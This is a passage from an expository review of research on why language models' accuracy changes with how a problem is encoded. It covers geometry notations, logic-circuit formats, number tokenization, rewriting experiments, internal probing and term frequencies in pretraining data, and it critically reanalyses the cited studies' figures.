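Jawandhia and colleagues illustrate how an uncommon encoding can add steps by counting the operations needed to find the area of a right triangle. In Euclidean form, they count one operation, half of base times height. In vector form, the solver finds two vectors from the coordinates of the corners (six subtractions in three dimensions), takes their cross product (six multiplications and three subtractions) and calculates its length (three squares and a square root). This total of 19 operations is slightly low because it leaves out adding the squares and halving the result.

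Suppose a model gets each step right with probability $p$, and a single slip spoils the answer. Its accuracy over $k$ steps is then $p^k$. If the model is 99 per cent reliable at each step,

$$0.99^{1} = 0.99 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.99^{19} \approx 0.83.$$

The difference is 16 points, more than the largest gap in GeoRepEval, which is 14 points for Claude Haiku 4.5. So a longer calculation could produce the whole vector gap even in a model equally familiar with both forms.

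The calculation assumes that every step is equally reliable, that errors are independent, that the model never corrects a mistake and that every step requires real arithmetic. The last assumption often fails. In the triangle with arrows 5**i** + 0**j** and 0**i** + 12**j**, there are no corner coordinates to subtract, and the cross product is 5 times 12 minus 0 times 0. Including the halving, that makes four operations, two of them trivial. Even if all four counted as real arithmetic, accuracy would be 96 per cent, only three points below the prose version.

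The same formula also gives the reliability per step needed to explain a gap between encodings. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 104 of the problems in at least one form, 94 of them in Euclidean form and 73 in vector form. If the vector versions took 18 extra steps, a reliability of 98.6 per cent per step would explain the difference. If they took only three extra steps, reliability would have to be about 92 per cent, which is hard to believe for arithmetic like 5 times 12. The explanation therefore depends on how many of the 158 problems need the long calculation, and Jawandhia and colleagues give a step count for only one. They acknowledge that they have no experiment that separates the length of the calculation from everything else that changes with the encoding.

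The errors are also unlikely to be independent. The models tested in GeoRepEval often picked the wrong vectors at the start, so their answers would have been wrong even if all the later arithmetic was correct.

### One circuit in fifteen formats

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Schema via Language Representation as the Next Frontier for LLM Intelligence*, compared many more encodings by writing the same logic circuits in fifteen formats. A logic gate turns input ones and zeros into a single one or zero. For example, an OR gate produces 1 if at least one of its inputs is 1, and a NOT gate reverses its single input. In each problem, the model is given a circuit of 12 to 16 gates and the values of five or six inputs, and has to work out how many of the circuit's outputs would change if one particular input were flipped. A program generated the circuits at random, so memorised answers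 are very unlikely. The paper reports 100 problems, but the scores fit 80 better, since all of Qwen3-32B's are multiples of 1/80.

The table shows accuracy in per cent for both models that Yang and colleagues tested, and the average length of Qwen3-32B's prompts.

| Format | Prompt tokens | Qwen3-32B | GPT-5-chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean expressions | 253 | 100.00 | 100.00 |
| Layered execution plan | 469 | 95.00 | 99.17 |
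| Lisp tree | 327 | 93.75 | 92.50 |
| Netlist | 535 | 92.50 | 100.00 |
| Graph adjacency | 541 | 90.00 | 100.00 |
| Natural language | 949 | 88.75 | 100.00 |
| Compact gate notation | 372 | 83.75 | 85.42 |
| Dependency chain | 417 | 73.75 | 79.17 |
| Reverse Polish | 274 | 71.25 | 72.08 |
| Dataflow | 469 | 45.00 | 85.42 |
| Matrix | 1,988 | 27.50 | 32.50 |
| Constraint format | 648 | 21.25 | 21.25 |
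| Partial truth table | 464 | 21.25 | 21.25 |
| Petri net | 1,002 | 13.75 | 20.83 |
| Signal trace | 423 | 12.50 | 20.42 |

Qwen3-32B's scores range from 100 per cent on Boolean expressions, where each output is a single formula, to 12.5 per cent on signal traces. It scored 88.75 per cent on natural language. Prompt length doesn't explain these differences. Reverse Polish notation, which puts each operator after its inputs, is less than a third as long as natural language, but Qwen3-32B scored 17.5 points lower on it.

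Yang and colleagues attribute the scores to the order in which an encoding presents information. A language model writes its working from beginning to end, so they expect it to do best when the text follows the order of signals through the circuit. In their view, Boolean expressions and the nested brackets of Lisp follow that order, while graph adjacency, which lists the circuit's connections, does not. They say Petri nets, a notation for systems in which many things happen at once, force the model to jump between distant parts of the text.

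Their own examples don't fit this account well. The graph adjacency example lists its connections gate by gate in the order the circuit computes them, and Qwen3-32B did slightly better on this format than on prose. Reverse Polish puts every input before its gate, which should be ideal under this account, yet the model did worse on it than on either of the other formats.

The netlist and dataflow formats are even harder to reconcile with this view. In the examples, both list the same gates with the same inputs and in the same order, at similar length. Qwen3-32B scored 92.5 per cent with the netlist, a style that hardware engineers use, and 45 per cent with the dataflow version, which presents the list as a pipeline of streams. Neither the number of steps nor their order can explain a difference of 47.5 points. Something in the notation must have lowered the score, and unfamiliarity is an obvious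 candidate.

However, Boolean expressions save the solver some work. One example asks what would happen if input IN_3 were flipped. In the Boolean version, IN_3 appears only in "IN_3 or not IN_3", which is true either way, so clearly no output changes. In the netlist, the solver has to find that one gate reverses IN_3 and that a later gate combines the result with IN_3 again. The Boolean version also leaves out four of the circuit's sixteen gates, because they don't lead to any output. Both models wrote about a fifth less when given Boolean expressions than when given prose.

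### Formats that leave out part of the problem

Comparing encodings only makes sense if each one contains the whole problem, and the signal trace does not. It records that the first gate received the values 1, 0 and 1, but not which inputs supplied them. Nobody could work out from this what flipping an input would do, so the question with the lowest score in the table can't be answered.

The partial truth table may have the same defect. Yang and colleagues describe it as a table of input values that traces how each gate evaluates. Unless it also names each gate's connections, a solver can't tell what a flipped input would affect. The constraint format should be complete, since they describe it as a list of the equations the signals must satisfy. But both models scored exactly 21.25 per cent on both formats, and GPT-5-chat came within a point of that on Petri nets and signal traces. Such similar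 scores would make sense if the models gave a stock answer that happened to be right for about 17 of 80 problems.

Other formats are ambiguous. Compact gate notation uses the letter N for NOT, NAND and NOR gates, although NAND and NOR can give different results for the same inputs. Reverse Polish doesn't mark how many inputs a gate takes, though some take two and others take three. The dependency chain labels a gate NAND and then writes its formula already negated, so anyone who reads it literally will negate twice. Both models scored lower on these three formats than on prose, possibly because of these faults.

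Without the faulty formats, the differences are much smaller. In the first six rows of the table, Qwen3-32B scored between 88.75 and 100 per cent and GPT-5-chat between 92.5 and 100. Four of GPT-5-chat's scores were perfect, including the one for prose.

The matrix is the best remaining candidate for an encoding that is much harder in itself. It shows the connections as a grid of ones and zeros, with a row and a column for each of up to 22 inputs and gates. To find what feeds a gate, the solver has to count along the grid, which is tedious for anyone. GPT-5-chat scored nearly twice as high as Qwen3-32B on the dataflow format but only five points higher on the matrix. But people rarely describe circuits this way, so the matrix is probably rare in training text too.

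### How tokens split up numbers

An encoding can also be awkward for a language model in a way that people would not notice. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 split long numbers into chunks of up to three digits, starting from the left, so 8302080 becomes 830, 208 and 0, and 3529456 becomes 352, 945 and 6. Their sum has one more digit, so it becomes 118, 315 and 36, and its chunks don't cover the same decimal places as those of the numbers being added. Commas solve this problem, because the chunks in 8,302,080 + 3,529,456 = 11,831,536 line up by place value.

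In *Tokenization counts*, Singh and Strouse (2024) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 90 additions of numbers with seven to nine digits, each preceded by eight solved examples in the same format. Adding commas to the numbers raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.6 to 97.8 per cent and GPT-4's from 84.4 to 98.9.

Commas are also the usual way to write large numbers in English, so familiarity might explain the improvement. To check, Singh and Strouse replaced the commas with other symbols, as in 8#302#080, and GPT-3.5 did about as well. This format is unlikely to be more common in training text than plain digits. They also considered whether the separators helped only by giving the model more tokens in which to compute. Putting separators in the wrong places, or adding spaces around the plus sign, also gave it extra tokens but did not produce the same improvement.

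GPT-3.5's errors also point to the misaligned chunks as the cause. In a larger set of problems, it got only 8.25 per cent of plain-digit sums right when the answer was longer than both of the numbers being added. In the sums it got wrong, it almost always got the first three digits right and the fourth wrong. Extra carries, which make addition harder for people, had no clear effect.

This is the best evidence that an encoding can be harder regardless of how common it is. But the eight examples in each prompt weaken it a little, because they all used the # symbol this way before GPT-3.5 reached the question. Singh and Strouse also found that accuracy was often lower with separators in the wrong places than with plain digits, and they suspect this is because such numbers are uncommon.

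The difficulty also depends on the model. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) reports that Qwen3 mostly reads numbers digit by digit, while Olmo 3 mainly uses groups of three. A number that splits badly for GPT-3.5 may be no trouble for Qwen3, so the difficulty isn't intrinsic in the strict sense that any solver would face it. *IGC* (2025), which describes a calculator built into Llama 3.1 8B, explains why grouping digits from the left causes trouble. Whether a digit stands for tens or thousands then depends on the length of the whole number, which makes each digit's place value harder to learn.

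Misaligned chunks can't explain much of the vector gap in GeoRepEval, because numbers like 5 and 12 fit in a single chunk whether they appear in prose or before the unit vector **i**.

### Equivalent puzzles that people find harder

Psychologists have found that people, too, can struggle much more with one version of a problem than with an equivalent one. In the 1970s, John Hayes and Herbert Simon rewrote the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves discs between pegs one at a time and may never put a larger disc on a smaller one. In one version, "Monster Move", three monsters pass globes of different sizes to each other. In another, "Monster Change", the monsters keep their globes but change the globes' sizes. The versions are isomorphs, meaning that every position and legal move in one has an exact counterpart in the other, so the shortest solution is the same length in both.

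People took about twice as long to solve Monster Change as Monster Move. When Kotovsky, Hayes and Simon tested a wider range of versions in 1985, the hardest took up to 16 times as long as the easiest, which was the original puzzle with discs and pegs. Kotovsky and Kushmerick summarise these results in *Processing Constraints and Problem Difficulty* (1991).

The step-counting argument can't account for this, because the puzzles take the same number of moves. Kotovsky and Kushmerick attribute the difference to memory. To check whether a move is legal in Monster Move, the solver compares globes that already exist. In Monster Change, the solver has to imagine a globe at its new size, remember it and compare it with another globe. When the researchers briefly showed people single moves and asked whether each was legal, people took longer if they had to imagine more things at once. The solver's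 tools matter as well. *Thinking With a Mouse*, a later experiment, found that people who could manipulate the puzzle directly solved Monster Change in half the time others needed with paper and pencil.

Familiarity may still have contributed to the 16-to-1 ratio, since people have experience with stacking objects but not with monsters resizing globes. Language models can refer back to any part of a prompt, so they don't share the human limit of holding about five things in mind, and there is no reason to expect them to find the same versions hard.

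Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Task, Different Statement*, started from these puzzles and rewrote 1,064 problems in mathematics, logic and programming without changing the task or the answer. In their main result, eight models' average accuracy rose from 56.0 to 83.6 per cent, but the higher figure counts a problem as solved if the model succeeded with the original or any of several rewrites. The rewrites that spelled out a problem's intermediate goals are a fairer test, because there was only one per problem. They left all the calculations to the model. Average accuracy with them was 60.5 per cent. GPT-4o-mini gained 19 points, GPT-5-mini gained one, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro lost almost three. Having to work out the intermediate goals seems to make problems harder for some weaker models, but not much harder for stronger ones.

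### Practice makes each step cheaper

Supporters of the training-data explanation can accept that vector solutions take more steps but argue that practice determines how much those steps matter. The puzzle experiments support this. People spent most of their time on slow moves that brought them no closer to the goal, and this phase lasted longer in the harder versions. Once they had learned the rules by using them, they finished within a minute or so, at about the same speed in every version. In the computer model that Kotovsky and Kushmerick built to imitate these solvers, each rule of Monster Change at first uses four or five units of memory, compared with three or four in Monster Move. With practice, every rule shrinks to one unit, so most of the extra difficulty disappears within a single session.

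The arithmetic for the vector problem is similar. If a model has a small probability $e$ of error at each step, it fails on a fraction of roughly $k \times e$ of the problems that take $k$ steps. The encoding affects $k$ and practice affects $e$, so their effects multiply. If practice raised reliability from 99 to 99.9 per cent per step, accuracy over 19 steps would rise from 83 to 98 per cent, and the gap between the vector and prose versions would shrink from 16 points to less than two.

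A gap of nearly the same size can appear even when both encodings take the same number of steps. Suppose each takes 19 steps, and the model is 99.9 per cent reliable on each step in the encoding it has practised and 99 per cent in the other. It would solve 98 per cent of problems in the first and 83 per cent in the second. Accuracy scores alone can't distinguish this case from the one in which the vector version takes more steps. Practice can also reduce the number of steps, since an experienced solver knows when to skip the cross product.

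If intrinsic difficulty were the whole explanation, models should be equally accurate on encodings that take the same number of steps and split into tokens in the same way. In *1,729 vs. १७२९*, Reddy, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) tested models on 336 calculations with the numbers written in six formats, including the American 922,436.38 and the common European 922.436,38. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B split both into the same groups of digits, with only the comma and the full stop swapped.

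Reddy and colleagues used a regression to separate the effect of the format from that of tokenization. Each additional token per digit reduced the odds of a correct answer by about 40 per cent, as expected if uncommon encodings are harder in themselves. But with tokens per digit held constant, the odds were still only about a tenth as high for the European format as for the American one. A model trained mainly on American text may well read the European 4.359 as a little more than four instead of more than four thousand. A model trained mainly on German or Spanish text would probably make the opposite mistake, so this difficulty comes from the training text and not from the format itself.

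## The view that models have the skill but the encoding fails to call it up

The other rival to the training-data explanation is that language models have often learned the right method but fail to use it when the wording is unfamiliar. Students can have the same problem. A student who can solve x² − 5x + 6 = 0 may get stuck on finding the sides of a rectangle with a perimeter of 10 and an area of 6, which leads to the same equation. The student knows the method but doesn't see that it applies, and a hint to write down an equation is often enough.

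If this view is right, rewriting a problem in a familiar encoding should close the accuracy gap without new training. An improvement counts as evidence only if the rewriting doesn't solve part of the problem and helps the uncommon version more than the common one. If both versions improve equally, the improvement comes from something other than the change of encoding.

The experiments described so far give mixed evidence for this view. A single worked example greatly improved GPT-4's base-8 addition, but naming the familiar problem behind an EHOP task left most of the gaps in place.

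### The convert-then-solve test

Jawandhia and colleagues had six of their eleven models convert coordinate and vector problems to Euclidean form, then solve them in a second pass. Gemini 2.5 Flash's score on vector problems rose from 45 to 97 per cent. The researchers conclude that the earlier failures "reflect representation sensitivity rather than inability".

However, Gemini 2.5 Flash also improved from 58 to 95 per cent on the Euclidean problems, which need no conversion. Something else in the procedure must have helped, and presumably helped with the vector problems too. Subtracting the Euclidean gain from the vector gain gives a better estimate of what the conversion contributed. The table shows this difference for all six models, with accuracy in per cent and gains in percentage points.

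| Model | Vector, before and after | Vector gain | Euclidean, before and after | Euclidean gain | Vector gain minus Euclidean gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 46 → 96 | 50 | 60 → 94 | 34 | 16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45 → 97 | 52 | 58 → 95 | 37 | 15 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 23 → 78 | 55 | 32 → 77 | 45 | 10 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 35 → 88 | 53 | 45 → 91 | 46 | 7 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 72 → 86 | 14 | 77 → 87 | 10 | 4 |
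| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 13 → 16 | 3 | 21 → 23 | 2 | 1 |

About two thirds of Claude Haiku 4.5's gain on vectors, 34 points of 50, is therefore not specific to vectors. For DeepSeek Chat, it is 46 points of 53. The rest of each gain, shown in the last column, is how much the gap between the two encodings shrank. The gap disappeared for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, so part of the researchers' interpretation still holds. Once these two models have rewritten the vector problems, they can solve them as reliably as the Euclidean ones.

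The case is weaker for the other models. With 158 problems, chance could easily produce the differences for GPT-OSS 20B and LLaMA 3.1 8B, and perhaps the one for DeepSeek Chat. The gap between two scores also has to shrink as both approach 100 per cent. DeepSeek Chat at first failed 55 per cent of Euclidean problems and 65 per cent of vector problems, then 9 and 12 per cent after the conversion. Its failure rate on vector problems did not fall relative to its rate on Euclidean ones.

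The Euclidean gains reduce the earlier doubt about faulty problems in GeoRepEval. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash solved about 95 per cent of the problems in this test, so most of the answer key must be right. The low scores in the direct test probably came from how the researchers posed the questions or scored the replies. For example, a second pass gives a model more room to work, which would help with any encoding.

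Jawandhia and colleagues give 52 points as the largest gain on vectors, but their own table shows gains of 53 points for DeepSeek Chat and 55 for Qwen 2.5 7B. They also say that low-capacity models did not benefit, but Qwen 2.5 7B is one of the two models they put in that class, so only the other, LLaMA 3.1 8B, supports the claim.

The other anomaly concerns Consistency@3, which measures how often a model's three answers match, whether they are right or wrong. Jawandhia and colleagues prove that it can never be lower than Invariance@3, because three answers that all match the key also match each other. Yet in the convert-then-solve test, Consistency@3 is lower than Invariance@3 for five of the six models. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, is reported to have solved 91.8 per cent of the problems in all three forms but given matching answers on only 74.1 per cent.

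This could happen if the scoring accepted both 3/2 and 1.5 as correct but counted them as different answers. The direct test shows no such conflict, so the researchers may have scored the two tests differently. More generous scoring in the second test would raise Euclidean and vector accuracy together, and the table shows both rising.

A better control would give every problem two passes and have the model restate the problem in its original notation during the first. If the vector gap still closed, the cause would be the extra pass rather than the Euclidean wording.

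### Choosing the best rewrite afterwards

Zhang and colleagues tested rewriting on a wider range of problems. Besides spelling out intermediate goals, they tried turning a task into a different kind, such as planning or checking, and removing the story to expose the facts and relations. A language model wrote the new versions without access to the answers. Automatic checks, GPT-4o and human reviewers then screened them for changes in meaning.

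The researchers reached their headline figure of 83.6 per cent, against 56.0 per cent for the original wording, by looking at the results and picking, for each problem and model, a version the model had solved. Nobody could do this in practice without already knowing the answers.

Picking afterwards inflates the score because it gives a model several chances and ignores the failures. There were at least six versions of most problems, counting the original. One of the paper's examples is a logic question whose only possible answers are "valid" and "invalid". A model that guessed on each of six versions would get at least one right with probability

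$$1 - 0.5^{6} \approx 0.98,$$

even if no version was any easier than another.

Zhang and colleagues ran controls for this possibility on one model, GPT-4o-mini. Pass@k, a common measure, is the share of problems a model solves in at least one of k attempts.

| What GPT-4o-mini was given | Solved at least once, per cent |
|---|---|
| Original wording, one attempt | 43.7 |
| Original wording, three attempts (pass@3) | 50.3 |
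| Original wording, six attempts (pass@6) | 54.8 |
| Original and five free paraphrases | 60.3 |
| Original and a fixed set of structured rewrites | 76.0 |
| Original and all structured rewrites | 80.7 |

Extra attempts and ordinary paraphrasing explain about half of the rise from 43.7 to 76.0 per cent. The remaining 16 points may come from a real benefit of structured rewrites. But they also differ from each other more than paraphrases do, so a model is less likely to fail on all of them for the same reason. That alone would raise the share of problems solved at least once.

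The cases in which rewriting did harm are more convincing, because picking the best result can only make harm look smaller. Recasting problems as a different kind of task lowered accuracy by about 24 points on search and classification problems, even though the researchers counted the best recast version of each. Wording clearly matters to these models, but this result shows that a poorly fitting version lowers accuracy, not that the original wording failed to call up a skill.

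The researchers also tested whether GPT-4o could choose a good rewrite in advance. They gave it a table of which rewrites had suited which types of problem, then let it choose for 1,064 new problems. It rewrote 199 of them. Accuracy on those 199 rose by 11.0 points on average, which lifted the overall score from 61.7 to 63.8 per cent. When GPT-4o chose without the table, accuracy on the problems it rewrote fell by 5.6 points. Random choices raised accuracy by 0.8 points.

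That average depends heavily on two models. Llama 3.1 8B gained 31.2 points and Llama 3.1 70B gained 17.1, while the other six averaged 6.6. For GPT-4o-mini, random choices produced a slightly larger gain than the table, 10.9 points against 9.5.

Some of the comparison figures are also inconsistent. With the choices GPT-4o made without the table, Llama 3.1 8B lost 1.0 point on the problems that changed, which were a fifth of the set, but 6.7 points on the whole set. The other problems kept their original wording, so the overall loss should have been about 0.2 points. The figures for the table-based choices are mostly consistent.

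A rewrite may improve a model's answer without calling up a hidden skill. In one of the programming tasks, GPT-4o-mini had to write code to add a tuple, a fixed sequence of values, to a list. It changed the existing list and failed the test. When the task was reworded as a question about what the list should look like afterwards, it returned a new list and passed. It could surely already write both programs, and the rewrite made clear which one the test required.

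*RePro* (2026) reports a similar effect in competition mathematics, using rewritten problems that had passed checks on their validity and answers. Some models improved, often because the new wording clarified a condition or standardised the notation, but many others did worse. The small model Qwen2-1.5B lost 21.1 points on the easiest problems.

### Rewriting only the failures

Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025) state this view most clearly in *Syntactic Blind Spots*. They argue that models get many school word problems wrong because the sentence structure is unfamiliar to them, rather than because they lack the mathematical skill. They tested five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on four sets of problems. For every question a model got wrong, they found one with a similar sentence structure that it had got right. They then had Llama 3 8B rewrite the failed question to match the structure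 of the other, and gave the new version to the original model.

On GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, Llama 3 8B solved 103 of the problems it had previously failed, which raised its reported accuracy from 75.4 to 83.3 per cent. Mistral 7B solved 151 of those it had failed and rose from 48.3 to 59.7 per cent. All five models improved on all four sets.

The researchers rewrote only the failed questions and added every recovery to the score, so the score was almost certain to rise and could not fall. A fair test would also rewrite the questions that the models got right and count how many they then got wrong. Llama 3 8B had solved about 995 of the 1,319 questions, so losing about one in ten of those would cancel the gain. Losses of that size are plausible, because in the study by Zhang and colleagues, the rewrites that GPT-4o chose without the table turned 13 per cent of right answers into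 wrong ones.

Llama 3 8B also wrote the new versions for every model, including Granite 7B, which solved only 24 per cent of GSM8K. The more capable rewriter may therefore have solved part of the problem for the weaker model. One rewrite replaced a story about a birthday trip to the circus with "They buy 7 tickets, each costing $44.00," which left the model that had failed the original little to do except multiply. A human reviewer checked only ten pairs for changes in meaning, and the models had solved the rewritten problem in all ten.

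Williamson and colleagues also found that the questions the models failed had more complex sentences, by a measure borrowed from research on human reading. On GSM8K, this held for all five models. But the largest part of the complexity score is a count of the nouns, names, numbers and verbs in the question. Questions with more of these words are longer and probably take more steps to solve, so the result also fits the view that some questions are harder for any solver. The researchers did not check which sentence structures are common in training text, so they only inferred from the models' failures that the structures were unfamiliar.

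### Asking for a program instead of an answer

Nath and colleagues varied the form of the reply as well as the form of the problem. They asked for either a final answer with no working or a short Python program, which they then ran.

Writing a program forces a model to set out the method explicitly. If a story or an unusual equation merely failed to call up the method, writing a program might narrow the performance gap between versions of a problem. As the first section noted, it did not do so reliably. However, Nath and colleagues say that programs revealed "strong latent reasoning capability" in models that had done badly when they gave only an answer.

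That improvement doesn't necessarily mean that the models had failed to recognise the right method before. In *Can LLMs Reason Abstractly Over Math Word Problems Without CoT?*, Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested whether models could find the right expression for a word problem, such as 12 × 50/60, separately from whether they could calculate it. Without written working, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models were better at finding expressions than at calculating them. Letting four of the models write out their steps improved their calculations by 58.7 points on average, but improved their expressions by only 17.6 points with numbers and 6.7 with letters. A program leaves the calculation to Python, so it would help a model that already understood the problem but couldn't do the arithmetic without written working.

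The programs also introduced new kinds of error. Most of Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors in that test were violations of the rules for the reply, not mistakes in mathematics. A wrong reply to any version of the problem is therefore weak evidence about whether a model has the skill.

The overall differences between bare answers and programs were small. Nath and colleagues report that the differences were statistically significant for stories and equations, but not for equations in words. Their published statistics imply about 2,500 replies for each version, roughly three times the 850 that 85 problems, five models and two tests would produce. If the models answered every question three times with random variation switched off, the repeats were nearly identical. Counting each question once would leave none of the differences significant at the researchers' threshold.

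### Evidence from inside the models

Researchers can also look at a model's hidden states, the lists of numbers it calculates for each token at each layer. Yang and colleagues did this for Qwen3-32B, using the logic circuits they had written in fifteen formats. They averaged the hidden states over all the tokens of each prompt and compared the averages at the last layer. Format accounted for 96.8 per cent of the variance, which left 3.2 per cent for differences between the circuits. They call this direct evidence that the model is limited by how its knowledge "is expressed at the surface", not by what it has learned.

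The figure does not show that the model reasons differently in each format. It was even higher, 97.8 per cent, at layer 0, where the model has only looked up a stored list of numbers for each token. Prompts in different formats contain different tokens. A matrix is mostly ones and zeros, while the prose version is mostly English words. An average over the whole prompt will mainly reflect that difference at both layer 0 and the last layer.

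A large part of a model's computation can also account for only a small share of the variance. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network trained to identify two features of its input, one simple and one complicated. The network learned both perfectly, but in the layer just before the output, the simple feature explained over 50 per cent of the variance and the complicated one about 5 per cent. The 3.2 per cent in Qwen3-32B could likewise contain all the information the model needs about the circuit.

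The clusters also don't match the failures. Boolean expressions and Lisp trees form separate clusters, yet Qwen3-32B solved more than 93 per cent of the problems in both formats. A model could therefore represent the formats in separate clusters and still use a shared method that works equally well on both.

To find out whether encodings share a method, researchers have to change the hidden states and see how the answer changes. Cheng and colleagues took part of the hidden state that Llama 3 8B had produced for a problem whose answer was x − y, and inserted it while the model was solving an addition problem with 5 and 3. The answer changed from 8 to 2. The model evidently represents "subtract" in a form it can use with both letters and numbers.

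Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, applied a similar technique to failures. They gave three Llama 3 models the same one-step calculations in symbols, as word problems and as Python code, and identified neurons (individual units of the network) that mattered in all three formats. When a model got a calculation right in one format and wrong in another, they copied the activity of the shared neurons from the successful attempt into the failed one. This corrected most of the errors, including more than 97 per cent of those in addition and subtraction.

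This is the best evidence that models can use the same machinery for different encodings, as the view requires. But the researchers copied the activity at the last token of the prompt, in layers where a simple statistical readout can already recover the answer, so the copied activity probably contained the answer itself. That would show that the formats share the final stage of the calculation, but it wouldn't explain why the failed attempt went wrong earlier. The calculations were also far simpler than a geometry problem, with one operation and numbers below 1,000.

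### Why successful rewriting also fits the other explanations

Supporters of the training-data explanation would expect rewriting vector problems in Euclidean form to close the gap, even in a perfectly controlled experiment, because the rewrite replaces a procedure the model has rarely seen with one it has seen often. Jawandhia and colleagues themselves say that their convert-then-solve result is consistent with a shortage of vector geometry in the training data. In their account, the model understands the geometry but has had too little practice with vector arithmetic.

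The two explanations can describe the same failure. A model has to learn from examples which method to use for a given wording. If the wording is rare in its training text, the model may learn the method well from other problems but never learn to connect it with that wording. It would then have the skill but fail to use it on that encoding, because it had seen too few examples of the wording.

Successful rewriting is equally consistent with the view that some encodings are intrinsically harder. To turn the arrows 5**i** + 0**j** and 0**i** + 12**j** into a right triangle with legs 5 and 12, a model has to work out that the arrows are at right angles and find their lengths. These steps are the extra work that the vector version requires, and they make up most of the problem. Once the first pass has done them, the second pass only has to compute half of 5 times 12. Splitting a long calculation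 into two shorter ones could make it more reliable even for a model that had seen both encodings equally often.

A more specific test would be a hint that names the method without converting the problem. A model told to use the cross product should succeed if it knows how but hadn't thought of it, and should still fail if it can't carry out the calculation reliably. The failed solutions in GeoRepEval that began with the correct vector formula suggest that such a hint may not help, because the encoding had already called up the right method and the model made its mistake in carrying it out.

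## What counting terms and formats in training corpora has shown

Researchers can test the training-data explanation by counting how often items appear in a published training corpus and checking whether models are more accurate on the more common ones. The earliest of these studies counted single numbers, and most later ones have counted words or short phrases rather than ways of writing a problem.

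### Common and rare numbers

Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, tested GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, and two smaller models, all trained on the Pile. They split the Pile at its spaces and counted every whole number of up to six digits. They also counted how often terms from a question and its answer, such as 23 and 18, or 23 and the answer 414, occurred within five words of each other.

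Their multiplication and addition questions, such as "What is 23 times 18?", combined about a hundred first numbers with second numbers from 1 to 50. Each prompt contained between zero and sixteen solved examples. The researchers ranked the first numbers by how common they were in the Pile and calculated a performance gap:

$$\Delta = \text{accuracy on the most common 10\%} - \text{accuracy on the rarest 10\%}.$$

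The table shows GPT-J's results, with accuracy in per cent and gaps in percentage points. The last column ranks questions by how often the first number occurs near the answer, which is closer to item frequency. In the rows marked #, that symbol replaced "times" or "plus", so the model had to work out the operation from the examples.

| Task | Solved examples | Accuracy | Gap by first number | Gap by first number and answer |
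|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 0 | 5.4 | 18.0 | 30.8 |
| | 2 | 35.9 | 77.6 | 89.9 |
| | 16 | 40.9 | 73.3 | 82.6 |
| Addition | 0 | 1.6 | 8.4 | 8.0 |
| | 2 | 88.2 | 16.8 | 21.9 |
| | 16 | 88.6 | 16.4 | 31.0 |
| Multiplication with # | 2 | 3.1 | 14.1 | 14.2 |
| | 16 | 11.0 | 39.6 | 42.6 |
| Addition with # | 2 | 7.8 | 18.1 | 28.3 |
| | 16 | 26.2 | 38.5 | 49.9 |

The multiplication gaps are very large, even though the rarer numbers also occur millions of times in the Pile. But common numbers also tend to be easier to multiply by. The most frequent tenth contains only about ten numbers, almost certainly including 1, 2 and 10. Multiplying by 1 only requires copying the other number, while multiplying by 87 takes several steps. Number size is therefore a confounder, because it varies with frequency and could itself cause the gap. The much smaller gap for addition is consistent with this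 explanation, since adding 87 is not much harder than adding 2.

One of the researchers' examples is harder to explain this way. GPT-J's accuracy differed by more than 20 points between multiplying by 24 and multiplying by 23, a less common number of almost the same size. They chose that pair as an illustration, though, so it may not be typical.

Razeghi and colleagues also tested seven conversions between units of time. With sixteen examples, GPT-J converted 58.4 per cent of minutes to seconds correctly. When they ranked the questions by how often the number occurred near the unit, the gap in accuracy between the most and least frequent numbers was 82.7 points. That task had only 79 questions, so each group contained about eight numbers. Converting decades to years only requires adding a zero. GPT-J was almost perfect at this with eight examples and the gap disappeared, so frequency apparently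 stops mattering when the method is easy enough.

The accuracy gap between common and uncommon numbers usually grew as the prompt included more examples, although for multiplication it peaked at two. Smaller models were less accurate and had smaller gaps, with their correct answers concentrated among the common numbers. Part of this pattern arises because low average accuracy limits the gap. A model that averages 3 per cent can't score more than 30 per cent on the tenth of questions with the most common numbers, so its gap can't exceed 30 points. Larger models and longer prompts raise accuracy, so the gap can grow even if dependence on frequency stays the same. Razeghi and colleagues make no causal claim and warn that they may not have eliminated every confounder.

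### Facts and the documents that contain them

The evidence is stronger for facts. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted documents that mention both the subject of a question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for "In what city was the poet Dante born?" They used this count, a term frequency for a pair of terms, to estimate how often the text contains the fact. In a sample of 300 documents, 33 per cent contained enough information to answer the question and another 27 per cent contained part of it.

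The largest BLOOM model, with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25 per cent of trivia questions correctly when around ten documents in its training text mentioned both the question's subject and its answer, and more than 55 per cent when around ten thousand did. Counting documents by subject alone or by answer alone predicted accuracy less well, and neither count tracked accuracy among questions whose subject and answer appeared together in fewer than five documents. By the same reasoning, counting pages that mention vectors would be a poor way to estimate how many show how to find an area with them.

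Kandpal and colleagues also considered whether questions about rare facts are simply harder. People answered a second set of questions with the relevant Wikipedia text in front of them, and they were most accurate about the facts that appeared in the fewest documents. This makes it unlikely that the questions about rare facts are badly worded, but because people had the text, it doesn't test whether those facts are harder to learn.

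The researchers then retrained a model, which gives better evidence of cause. They first trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4 and sampled 100 questions from each frequency range. They then deleted every document that mentioned both the subject and the answer of a sampled question, and trained a second model on what remained. The second model did much worse on questions that originally had many such documents. Both models did badly on questions that originally had few.

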